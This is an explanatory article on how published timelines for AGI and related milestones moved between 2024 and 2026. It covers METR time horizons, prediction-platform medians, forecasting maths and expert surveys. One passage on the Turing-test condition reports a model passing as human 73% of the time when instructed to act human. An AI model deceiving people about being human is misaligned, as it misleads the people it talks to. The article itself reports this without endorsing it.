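# How forecasts of advanced AI moved after reasoning models, 2024 to 2026

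## What was being forecast and how to read a change of date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most public discussion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, although forecasters define it differently and some avoid the term. A complete forecast is a probability distribution over dates, but newspapers and social media usually report a single year.

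Published timelines moved three times between late 2024 and late 2026. From late 2024 to spring 2025, they moved earlier, after OpenAI introduced its first "reasoning models", o1 and o3. From about mid-2025 to January 2026, they moved later. They then moved earlier again, and were still moving earlier in November 2026.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast on AI, recorded an account of the first two moves. By then the median on the forecasting platform Metaculus had gone from July 2031 to November 2033 in about a year. Experts were soon shortening their timelines again, and the published text needed a February addendum to explain why. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably become able to take over AI research during 2027. Nine days later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was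 seriously wrong’*, for the news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year.

### Reasoning models

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. For years, the reliable way to build a better model was to make the pretraining run bigger, but by late 2024 there were reports that the gains from doing this had begun to slow.

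Reasoning models gave developers another way to improve AI. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, whereas earlier models mostly had to answer straight away. Developers teach this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a maths question with a known result or code with tests to pass. Training then makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that partial progress can also count if a program can detect it. Since no person has to grade the attempts, a company can run the process on as many problems as it has chips for.

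A model costs more to run when it reasons for longer. Inference means running a finished model, and inference scaling means getting better answers by using more computation on each question. A company pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time somebody asks something. In late 2024 OpenAI passed ARC-AGI-1, a difficult reasoning test, using about $4,500 of computation per question. According to 80,000 Hours, the model wrote notes as long as an encyclopaedia on puzzles that an ordinary person solves easily. A year later OpenAI got the same performance for $11 per question.

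Forecasters cared about o1 and o3 partly because the models offered a new way to use computation just as the old way was disappointing. People in the industry also hoped that reasoning learned on maths and code would carry over to work that no program can check, such as organising an event. Training models to follow instructions had generalised surprisingly well in this way. If reasoning did the same, more spending might cover much of the remaining distance to AGI.

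Even then, some forecasters moved their dates later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. His main reason was an argument by two colleagues about the gap between benchmark scores and real work, but he suspected that the pretraining slowdown had made the argument easier to believe.

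### METR's time horizon

Forecasters rely most on a measurement called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

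According to Wiblin, the horizon doubled about every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that, which raised its yearly growth from a little over threefold to eightfold. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours and had reached the top of METR's task set, so it was becoming less able to measure further progress.

It is easy to read too much into the number. METR's tasks are cleanly specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, the sort of work that suits RLVR best. The human timings come from people who are new to the code, and Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that at this difficulty a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes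 the rest, so more attempts help only with the middle group.

The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies.

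To get a date from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, then extend the curve to that point. Both steps are uncertain. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which extrapolates METR's data, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 1,200, or slightly more than ten doublings. That many doublings would take about three years and five months at four months each, or about six years at seven months each.

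The shape of the curve can matter as much. The project's preferred curve is "superexponential", meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. With Kokotajlo's other settings fixed, this curve gave full coding automation in 2029. A plain exponential gave 2034, or 2030 at the recent four-month pace. The theoretical argument for the superexponential is that AI will eventually beat humans at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date. A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog disagreed, arguing that a superhuman engineer needs only a horizon longer than a human career, perhaps 40 years, which a plain exponential can reach. By August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were calling these "huge weaknesses" of the method and had added two other measures, the speedup that AI gives to software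 engineers and the revenue of AI companies.

### The milestones

The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts a sequence of narrower milestones. Metaculus and the largest survey of AI researchers each use their own definition.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Physical work included? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | No |
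| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI | No |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No |
| Metaculus's "general AI system" | One system meets four conditions, including robotic ability | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

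The first three rows are in order of difficulty. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the AC definition in the table. SAR differs from AC in "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. A company with an AC could run its experiments much faster and still depend on people to choose them. TED-AI extends the comparison beyond AI research to the rest of intellectual work. The project's working test is whether the AI could automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. When Kokotajlo or Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the project, gives a date for "AGI", they mean TED-AI.

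Older forecasts from the same group use a different coding milestone, the Superhuman Coder (SC). An SC matches the output of an AI company with 30 copies of each coder, all as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast. AC has a weaker efficiency requirement, so an AC date should come somewhat before an SC date from the same forecaster. In December 2025 the project also weakened the requirement for an SAR, which now has to match the company's best researchers rather than those researchers sped up and multiplied thirtyfold.

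Metaculus's question does not fit neatly on this ladder. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises it as too strict, because it requires robotic skills and robotics lags behind the rest of AI, but also as too loose, because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific ideas. A system could therefore qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. HLMI is above TED-AI on the ladder because "every task" includes manual work.

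The 2023 survey of AI researchers, which uses HLMI, shows how much the wording can matter. Its 50% date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations are made of tasks, as 80,000 Hours points out, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Respondents may have imagined jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep reserving for people, or they may not have thought hard about either question. Anyone comparing the 2116 figure with a forecast of AC in the early 2030s would find a gap of more than eighty years, and could not tell how much of it came from disagreement about AI.

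Forecasts from a single group need the same care, because they can cover different milestones. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 but gave TED-AI only a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Croxton's headline refers to superintelligence, which is a different milestone from both. The AI Futures Project uses that term only for AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

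A date can also be conditional. Until August 2026, the project had not settled whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI development, and some of its forecasters had been assuming that nobody would. Since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its dates have been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster with the same technical views who expected a slowdown could give a later date for when the event will actually happen.

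### Median and mode

The median of a forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival. The mode is the single most likely date. The two coincide in a symmetrical distribution with one peak, but AI timelines are rarely symmetrical. A milestone cannot arrive in the past but can easily take decades longer than expected, so the distribution tends to be right-skewed, rising quickly to its peak and then falling slowly over later dates.

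Lifland's forecast for AC at the end of December 2025 is a good example of a right-skewed distribution. It gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085, so the first two dates are five years apart and the last two more than fifty. Three points don't determine the most likely date, but a log-normal curve, which has a similar skew, gives a rough idea of it. A log-normal drawn through the first two points peaks in the autumn of 2027, nearly five years before its median. It reaches 90% in about 2054, so Lifland's own forecast has a longer tail. A forecaster with such a curve could truthfully name 2027 as the most likely year while giving only even odds of arrival by mid-2032.

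Mixing modes with medians caused confusion about AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year (the mode), but their medians were later. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the group complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. For Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts, that comparison goes from 2027 to December 2030 and suggests a delay of nearly four years. His median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years.

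A subtler problem arises when an author builds a scenario by asking, at each step, what is most likely to happen next. A commenter in the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* argued that this produces a date even earlier than the mode. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose a milestone needs four stages in a row, and each takes a year on average but has an exponential distribution, whose most likely value is zero. The four most likely durations then add up to zero years, although the most likely total is three years.

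### Why a median date slips when nothing happens

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone has the same yearly chance *h* of arriving however long people have already waited. The probability that it has still not arrived after *t* years is then e^(−*ht*). The median is the point at which this falls to one half:

e^(−*ht*) = 1/2, so *t* = ln 2 / *h* ≈ 0.69 / *h*

With *h* = 0.1, a continuous rate that corresponds to a 9.5% chance within any one year, the median wait is 6.9 years. On 1 January 2025 the median date is therefore December 2031. If the year passes without the milestone and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median wait on 1 January 2026 is still 6.9 years, so the median date moves to December 2032. The date slips by a year even though the forecaster has had no bad news and has not changed their mind about how AI works.

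In real forecasts *h* is not constant, but non-arrival alone can never move a median date earlier, because it only removes probability from months that have passed. The median slips at a rate equal to the yearly chance now divided by the yearly chance around the median date, so a forecaster who expects the chance to climb as AI improves should see the date slip by less than a year per year. On the log-normal curve drawn through Lifland's AC forecast, where the chance starts near zero, eighteen months without arrival would move the median from mid-2032 to mid-2033.

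A forecast date can also move back by more than a year for each year that passes. 80,000 Hours describes 2028 to 2032 as a make-or-break window, because by about 2032 AI will be using so much of the world's chips and electricity that its supply of both can no longer grow at the present rate. If forecasters accept this and their median is later than 2032, each uneventful year in the window should push their date back by more than a year.

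So there are two quantities to follow, the date and the time remaining, and the AI Futures Project's record of Lifland's AGI medians shows both. When a forecast names only a year, the project plots it at the middle of that year. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced in April 2026.

| When Lifland gave the forecast | Median date for AGI (TED-AI) | Years remaining |
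|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | mid-2035 | 11.0 |
| December 2024 | mid-2032 | 7.5 |
| April 2025 | mid-2031 | 6.2 |
| July 2025 | mid-2033 | 8.0 |
| November 2025 | mid-2035 | 9.6 |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | 9.0 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | 7.2 |

Between April and November 2025, the date moved four years later. A constant yearly chance would account for seven months of that, and the other three years and five months reflect a change of view. The half-year step back in January 2026 may only reflect the switch from naming a year to naming a month. The Metaculus median slipped by 28 months while about 13 passed, so a constant yearly chance alone would have produced nearly half of the slip.

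A forecast can keep the same date while the yearly chance it implies rises. Kokotajlo named 2027 as his median year for AGI in December 2022 and still named it in January 2025, when the time remaining had fallen from about four and a half years to two and a half. Assuming a constant yearly chance within each forecast, the implied *h* rose from about 0.15 to about 0.28.

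## Prediction platforms: Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Prediction platforms combine many people's forecasts into one number and keep it up to date, which makes them useful for finding when opinion changed. On Metaculus, users enter a probability distribution over dates, and the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Users don't bet, but they earn a score when a question resolves. Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket are markets. If a contract pays one dollar when an event happens and costs 27 cents, traders are in effect giving the event a 27% chance. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, use real money. Manifold uses play money called mana.

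### What counts as general AI on Metaculus

The Metaculus medians of July 2031 and November 2033 belong to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The question resolves when a single unified system can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human while exchanging text, images and audio files
- assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions
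- score at least 75% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and at least 90% on average
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, with one attempt at each

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money copy of the question, requires that at least some humans be able to meet each condition.

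One system has to meet every condition, so the question cannot resolve before the slowest of them. If *T* is the resolution date and *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which AI first meets each condition, then

*T* ≥ max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄), so P(*T* ≤ *t*) ≤ the smallest of the four P(*T*ᵢ ≤ *t*)

The median for the whole question therefore cannot be earlier than the latest of the medians for its four conditions. A forecaster who expects the coding condition to be met in 2027 and the robotics condition in 2031 could move the coding date to 2025 and would still have to answer 2031 or later for the whole question.

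Reasoning models help most with the coding condition. GPT-4 scored only 22% on APPS. On SWE-bench Verified, a different test of real software problems, scores rose from 22.4% for GPT-4 to 71.7% for o3. The exam condition was nearly met before o1, since GPT-4o averaged 88.7% on MMLU.

The other two conditions hold the date back however much reasoning models improve. Practice on maths and code does not teach a machine to handle small plastic parts, and in early 2025 robotics was probably the slowest of the four to advance. The Turing test requires the system to pretend to be a person. In a discussion on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one trader pointed out that the big AI companies try to stop their models from deceiving people, and so expected a test of deception to resolve a year or two late. Another thought that judges who knew the weaknesses of current models would fill the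 test with trick questions, which many humans would fail too. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, had by then taken a shorter, easier test with instructions to act human, and participants picked it as the real person 73% of the time.

Better coding alone could not have justified the median moving nearly two years earlier after o3, because the question also requires a system that can assemble a model Ferrari. Forecasters may have expected AI to speed up robotics research. They may also have been answering the broad question in the title and paying less attention to the detailed conditions, in which case the date would reflect their opinion about AGI in general more than their opinion about when those conditions will be met.

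### How the Metaculus date moved

| Date of the reading | Median | Middle half of the distribution | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2024 (two days after o3) | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 7.0 |
| Start of January 2025 | July 2031 | | 6.5 |
| Early February 2025 | mid-2030 | December 2026 to March 2039 | 5.4 |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 5.1 |
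| 9 August 2025 (two days after GPT-5) | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | 6.9 |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 7.6 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | | 7.8 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 4.0 to 4.5 |

The July 2031 figure that 80,000 Hours gives for the start of 2025 fits the question's history on Metaculus. The median was 1 January 2032 on 22 December 2024 and 4 April 2030 two months later, and both July 2031 and the mid-2030 figure for early February fall between those dates. The December median already includes three months of reaction to o1, but probably little reaction to o3, because the median moves only when forecasters update their answers. The 21-month drop that followed is the clearest sign on any of the platforms that reasoning models brought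 forecasts forward.

The forecast moved 28 months later, from July 2031 to November 2033. The two readings were about 13 months apart, so the time remaining grew by only about 15 months, from roughly 6.5 years to 7.8.

The starting month also makes a large difference. Between 22 December 2024 and January 2026, the forecast date moved 22 months later, and the time remaining grew by less than one year. Between 22 February 2025 and January 2026, the date moved 43 months later, and the time remaining grew by 2.7 years. The familiar figure of about two and a half years comes from starting at the beginning of January 2025, partway through a steep fall.

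Nearly two-thirds of that 43-month shift happened before GPT-5 could have had much effect. Two days after OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, the Metaculus median was already July 2032, 27 months later than the February median. Some commentators treated GPT-5 as proof that progress had stopped. 80,000 Hours places the change of mood in the second half of 2025, but it was well under way on Metaculus by then, even though the much-discussed *AI 2027* scenario had come out in April. New forecasters may account for some of the change. The question gained 62 forecasters in the two months before 22 February and 242 in the five and a half months after it, and the median gives more weight to recent forecasts, which increases newcomers' influence.

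The median date moved back toward the present even faster in 2026. Longterm Wiki's copy of the question shows September 2032 on 15 March. The latest Metaculus median is 8 November 2030, three years earlier than in January. That is within seven months of the February 2025 median, but the distribution is now narrower. Its lower quartile is about 17 months later than in February 2025, which was nearly unavoidable after most of 2025 and 2026 passed without general AI. The upper quartile is 18 months earlier, so forecasters now give less weight to general AI arriving in the late 2030s or later.

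### The weaker Metaculus question

Anthony (2020) wrote an easier Metaculus question that doesn't require a robot. A "weakly general" system has to pass a simpler Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, and do well on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages. It also has to explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, after less than 100 hours of play. The Decoder describes these as things a typical college graduate can do easily. A single system must do them all and be able to explain how it works.

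The Atari game and the single-system rule look like the obstacles. In March 2025, when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29%, a trader gave those two reasons for betting against it. AI companies have little commercial reason to teach their main models an old Atari game. However, Metaculus (2023) also accepts a credible statement from the developers that their system qualifies. If people disagree, the question's author and two experts decide.

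Earlier changes in this question's median put the swings of 2025 in proportion. According to an article in The Decoder, the median moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 about a year before the article appeared, and then to January 2026 by 2023. That last change, of nearly 17 years in about a year, came before any reasoning models existed.

The median on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has moved later since OpenAI announced o3. It was 11 December 2026 just after the announcement and 17 October 2027 in late October 2025. Each date was about two years away at the time, so the median slipped only by about as much time as had passed. Over the same ten months, the median for the harder question slipped by 17 months. The median for weakly general AI barely changed when GPT-5 was released, moving from 2 May 2027 in July 2025 to 19 April 2027 at the end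 of August. The latest median is 3 September 2027.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligent AI will take to follow weakly general AI, and the latest median is 28.1 months. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. The forecasts do not strictly contradict each other, because medians of skewed distributions do not add up exactly and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the order would be odd if "general AI" only meant AI that matches people at intellectual work. It makes more sense if forecasters expect the robot or Turing test requirement to be met late.

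### Manifold's yearly markets

A Manifold user called RemNi created a separate AGI market for each year. The description defines AGI as AI that can in theory perform any intellectual task that a human can, and it mentions learning quickly and from experience. It doesn't require benchmark scores or robotics. The system must also have been announced publicly before the deadline.

In early February 2025, traders gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving before 2026, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. That puts the median in the first half of 2028, about two years earlier than the Metaculus median at the time. The robotics condition may explain much of the difference.

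| Date of the reading | Chance of AGI before 2028 | Expected year on "AGI When?" |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 47% | |
| April 2025 | | 2031 |
| May 2025 | | 2034 |
| Late October 2025 | 15% | |
| December 2025 | | 2032 |
| May 2026 | 15% | 2046 |

By late October, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* had fallen to 15%. A market with a fixed deadline should drift down as time runs out if nothing happens. If traders had kept the yearly chance implied by 47%, the price would have been about 38% by then. One trader's comment on the page may explain the other 23 points. The trader thought another acceleration would take a new paradigm beyond reasoning models, and that this was plausible within two years.

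In May 2026, the Manifold market was still at 15%. Because there was half a year less to go, the same probability implied a yearly chance about a third higher than in October. Optimism had therefore recovered somewhat on Manifold too, though much less than on Metaculus.

The last column comes from Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year AI passes a high-quality adversarial Turing test. Manifold uses it for the countdown clock on its AI page, but it is a poor guide to opinion. Its expected year moved by three years between April and May 2025. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it went from 2032 to 2046, while the Metaculus median moved earlier. Markets on the same site can also give different dates at the same time. Around December 2025, The Information reported that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to come before or after 2036, four years later than the date on the clock.

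### Kalshi and Polymarket

The real-money contracts are mostly about announcements. According to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, Polymarket's 2025 contract would pay out if OpenAI or an official representative announced by 31 December that the company had created AGI. Early that February, the price was 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi for the same event. Manifold traders gave AGI itself a 14% chance of existing by the end of the year.

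OpenAI might have announced AGI before achieving it. The announcement could have served as marketing. OpenAI also reportedly had an agreement under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which the two companies had defined as AI able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI did not announce AGI, and the last Polymarket trades were at a tenth of a cent.

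| Date of the reading | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 24% during 2025 | 27% during 2025 |
| About December 2025 | 11% to 15% during 2026 | 11% to 15% during 2026 |
| Early February 2026 | 42% before 2030 | |
| April 2026 | 15% before 2027; 26% before 2028; 44% before 2030 | |
| 18 May 2026 | | 14% before 2027 |
| 3 June 2026 | | 12% before 2027 |

The Information gave the December figures as one range for both exchanges. The 42% comes from PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026), and the April prices come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which lists the Kalshi contract. Between February and April, the price for an announcement before 2030 rose by only two points, while the Metaculus median moved a year or more earlier.

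The April prices imply about a 13% chance that OpenAI will make its announcement in 2027 if it has not done so before then, and about the same chance for 2028 and 2029 on the same condition. In a forecast of capability, the yearly chance would normally rise as AI improves. A flat rate fits better with traders guessing when the company will choose to make the announcement.

The gap between announcement and achievement is even wider in a Kalshi contract that covers any company. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* listed it at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. Claims of "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" do not count, but any public or private company qualifies, so a press release from an obscure start-up claiming AGI might be enough.

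### Criticisms of platform forecasts

People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and those who answer a question about AGI are probably more interested in AI than most people and may be more easily impressed by it. This is a good reason to distrust the forecast date itself, but it matters less for shifts in that date. If the same sort of people answer throughout, their bias affects every reading and mostly cancels out when one date is subtracted from another. Enthusiasm for AI also cannot easily explain why the median moved later for most of 2025. However, the mix of forecasters may have changed, since the number forecasting on the general AI question grew by about a third between December 2024 and the latest reading.

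Traders have little incentive to bet on a question that may take many years to resolve. In 2022 a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers prediction markets, called this a classic problem, saying it is not worth locking up money for ten years to correct a price. The Kalshi contract for an announcement before 2030 has the same problem over a shorter period. Suppose that in April 2026 a trader thought the true chance was 35%, not the 44% implied by the price. Betting against the announcement cost 56 cents and had an expected payout of 65 cents at the end of 2029, a return of about 4% a year before fees. A savings account might match that with no risk. Unless the exchange paid interest on the stake, few people would have much reason to correct a price that was nine points too high.

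Play money has the same drawback. A trader on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* wrote that NO was the only reasonable bet, but just for someone with more mana and the patience to wait for resolution. The wait probably raises the prices of unlikely events, since people betting against them have to tie up most of the stake. The Astral Codex Ten commenter mentioned loans and perpetual swaps, which are contracts with no end date, as possible remedies. Metaculus users have no money to lock up, but their scores on these questions also depend on a resolution that may be many years away.

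Kalshi and Polymarket have different ways of deciding whether an event has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that a staff member decides on Kalshi. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on disputed cases, and those on the losing side forfeit some of their holdings. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* rates the resolution risk of the Polymarket contract as low, but ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the contract relies on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them. If an executive said in an interview that the company had "basically" built AGI, traders could disagree about whether that counted as an announcement.

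Manifold users have already had such an argument over the site's yearly AGI markets. After RemNi deleted their account, no one was left to interpret these markets. A moderator proposed tying them to the Turing test market, but several traders objected that they had bet on something more demanding. The moderator then favoured a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over a remote employee's job. One trader replied that this was still too weak, because such a worker might do useful work without learning from experience, as the original description required. The moderator also disclosed a large bet against AGI arriving in the next few years. In November 2025, Manifold's moderators tied the yearly markets to another market, on the year in which AGI arrives.

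The dispute makes the fall from 47% to 15% harder to interpret, because some traders may have lowered their estimates after deciding that the rules would be strict. The moderator replied that the exact definition made little difference to their own betting, since they did not expect AI to meet any of the candidate definitions soon. That reply is fair while AI is far from meeting any of them, but it becomes weaker as AI improves, because a system could pass the Turing test, or do most remote jobs, years before it met the strictest definition.

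## Surveys of forecasters, researchers and superforecasters

The forecasters behind a platform's median change from month to month, and outsiders know little about them. Survey organisers can describe whom they asked and when, so surveys are better for comparing kinds of forecaster. They are worse for tracking opinion over time because most run once a year at most, and results can take long to appear. AI Impacts, which runs the largest survey of AI researchers, published its late-2024 results 21 months after collecting them.

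### The AI Digest survey and o3

AI Digest, a website of AI explainers and demonstrations, ran a survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering and compares the forecasts made before and after the announcement.

For the end of 2025, respondents forecast the best AI score on each of five benchmarks, OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models, the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem.

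Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They were not typical experts, and of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. If o3 surprised even a group with these expectations, it probably surprised most other people too.

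The announcement of o3 surprised forecasters. Those who answered the survey afterward generally expected more progress than those who answered before, and the difference was large on FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score before o3 was 2%. AI Digest's best guess for o3, which relied on estimates of its running cost, was 24%, already above the early respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

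Later forecasts were higher, which suggests that o3 changed forecasters' minds, but different people answered early and late. If excitement about o3 brought in new respondents who were already optimistic, the later forecasts would have been higher even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Digest also updated the reference scores beside the questions partway through the survey, so later respondents started from higher numbers.

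Some of the rise in FrontierMath forecasts simply reflected the 24% score. Respondents were forecasting the best score by the end of 2025, so anyone who accepted that result had to forecast at least 24%. A respondent could therefore raise a forecast from 15% to 30% without expecting AI to improve any faster after December.

Forecasters can also raise their benchmark forecasts without expecting AGI sooner. Epoch AI points to Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who differ crucially in how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with his view could have been impressed by o3's score without changing their timeline.

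### How the AI Digest forecasts fared

Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with what had happened by the end of 2025.

| Question | Value when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks | 0.60 at first, 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% at first, 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: problems from hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
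| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 2% at first, 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, the AI's starting code scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1. The forecast was nearly exact, although the result comes from only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

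The median FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks just as good, but it combines two groups with different forecasts. Respondents who answered before o3 had a median below 24%, so the median among those who answered afterwards must have been at least 40%. The earlier forecasts were mostly far too low, and the later ones were about right or too high.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents had argued that its coding tasks were especially well suited to reasoning models. Epoch AI thought this was a good argument and was slightly puzzled that scores had not come closer to 90%. The forecasts may have been too high partly because some respondents extrapolated from o3's score of 71.7%. AI Digest did not count that score because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem. Under the survey's rules, the record at the end of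 December was 62%.

For Cybench, by contrast, the starting score given to respondents was too low. AI Digest told them that the best score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. Epoch AI adds that some respondents did not extrapolate the trend, and that many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous.

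The forecast for public concern was more than three times the actual result, while the forecast for revenue was only about half the actual figure. The starting figure for revenue was also out of date, because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. The correct total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from that starting point, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

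OpenAI's risk ratings also rose more than respondents expected. Respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance that it would raise its model autonomy rating, and it raised both. They gave a 30% chance of a "high" rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI counts that as having happened too, although Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the question unresolved after OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025.

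These results make the second move in timelines harder to explain. Over 2025, the Metaculus median date for general AI slipped by more than two years, yet benchmark scores roughly matched the forecasts of a group that expected unusually fast progress, and revenue far exceeded them. Forecasters who lengthened their timelines that year must therefore have had some reason other than AI generally improving more slowly than optimists expected. They may have decided that benchmark scores meant less than they had thought.

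Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it was not possible to tell from the scores whose timeline was right.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Digest took its definition of HLMI from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has since 2016 surveyed researchers who publish at top AI venues. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, while researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Most of this 17-year gap probably comes from differences in who answered, though o1 also came out in the year or so between the surveys.

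| AI Impacts survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for automating all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The 2016 date and the 2059 figure come from AI Impacts' preliminary report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, describes 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result, which implies 2060 rather than 2059. The HLMI dates are conditional on science continuing without major disruption.

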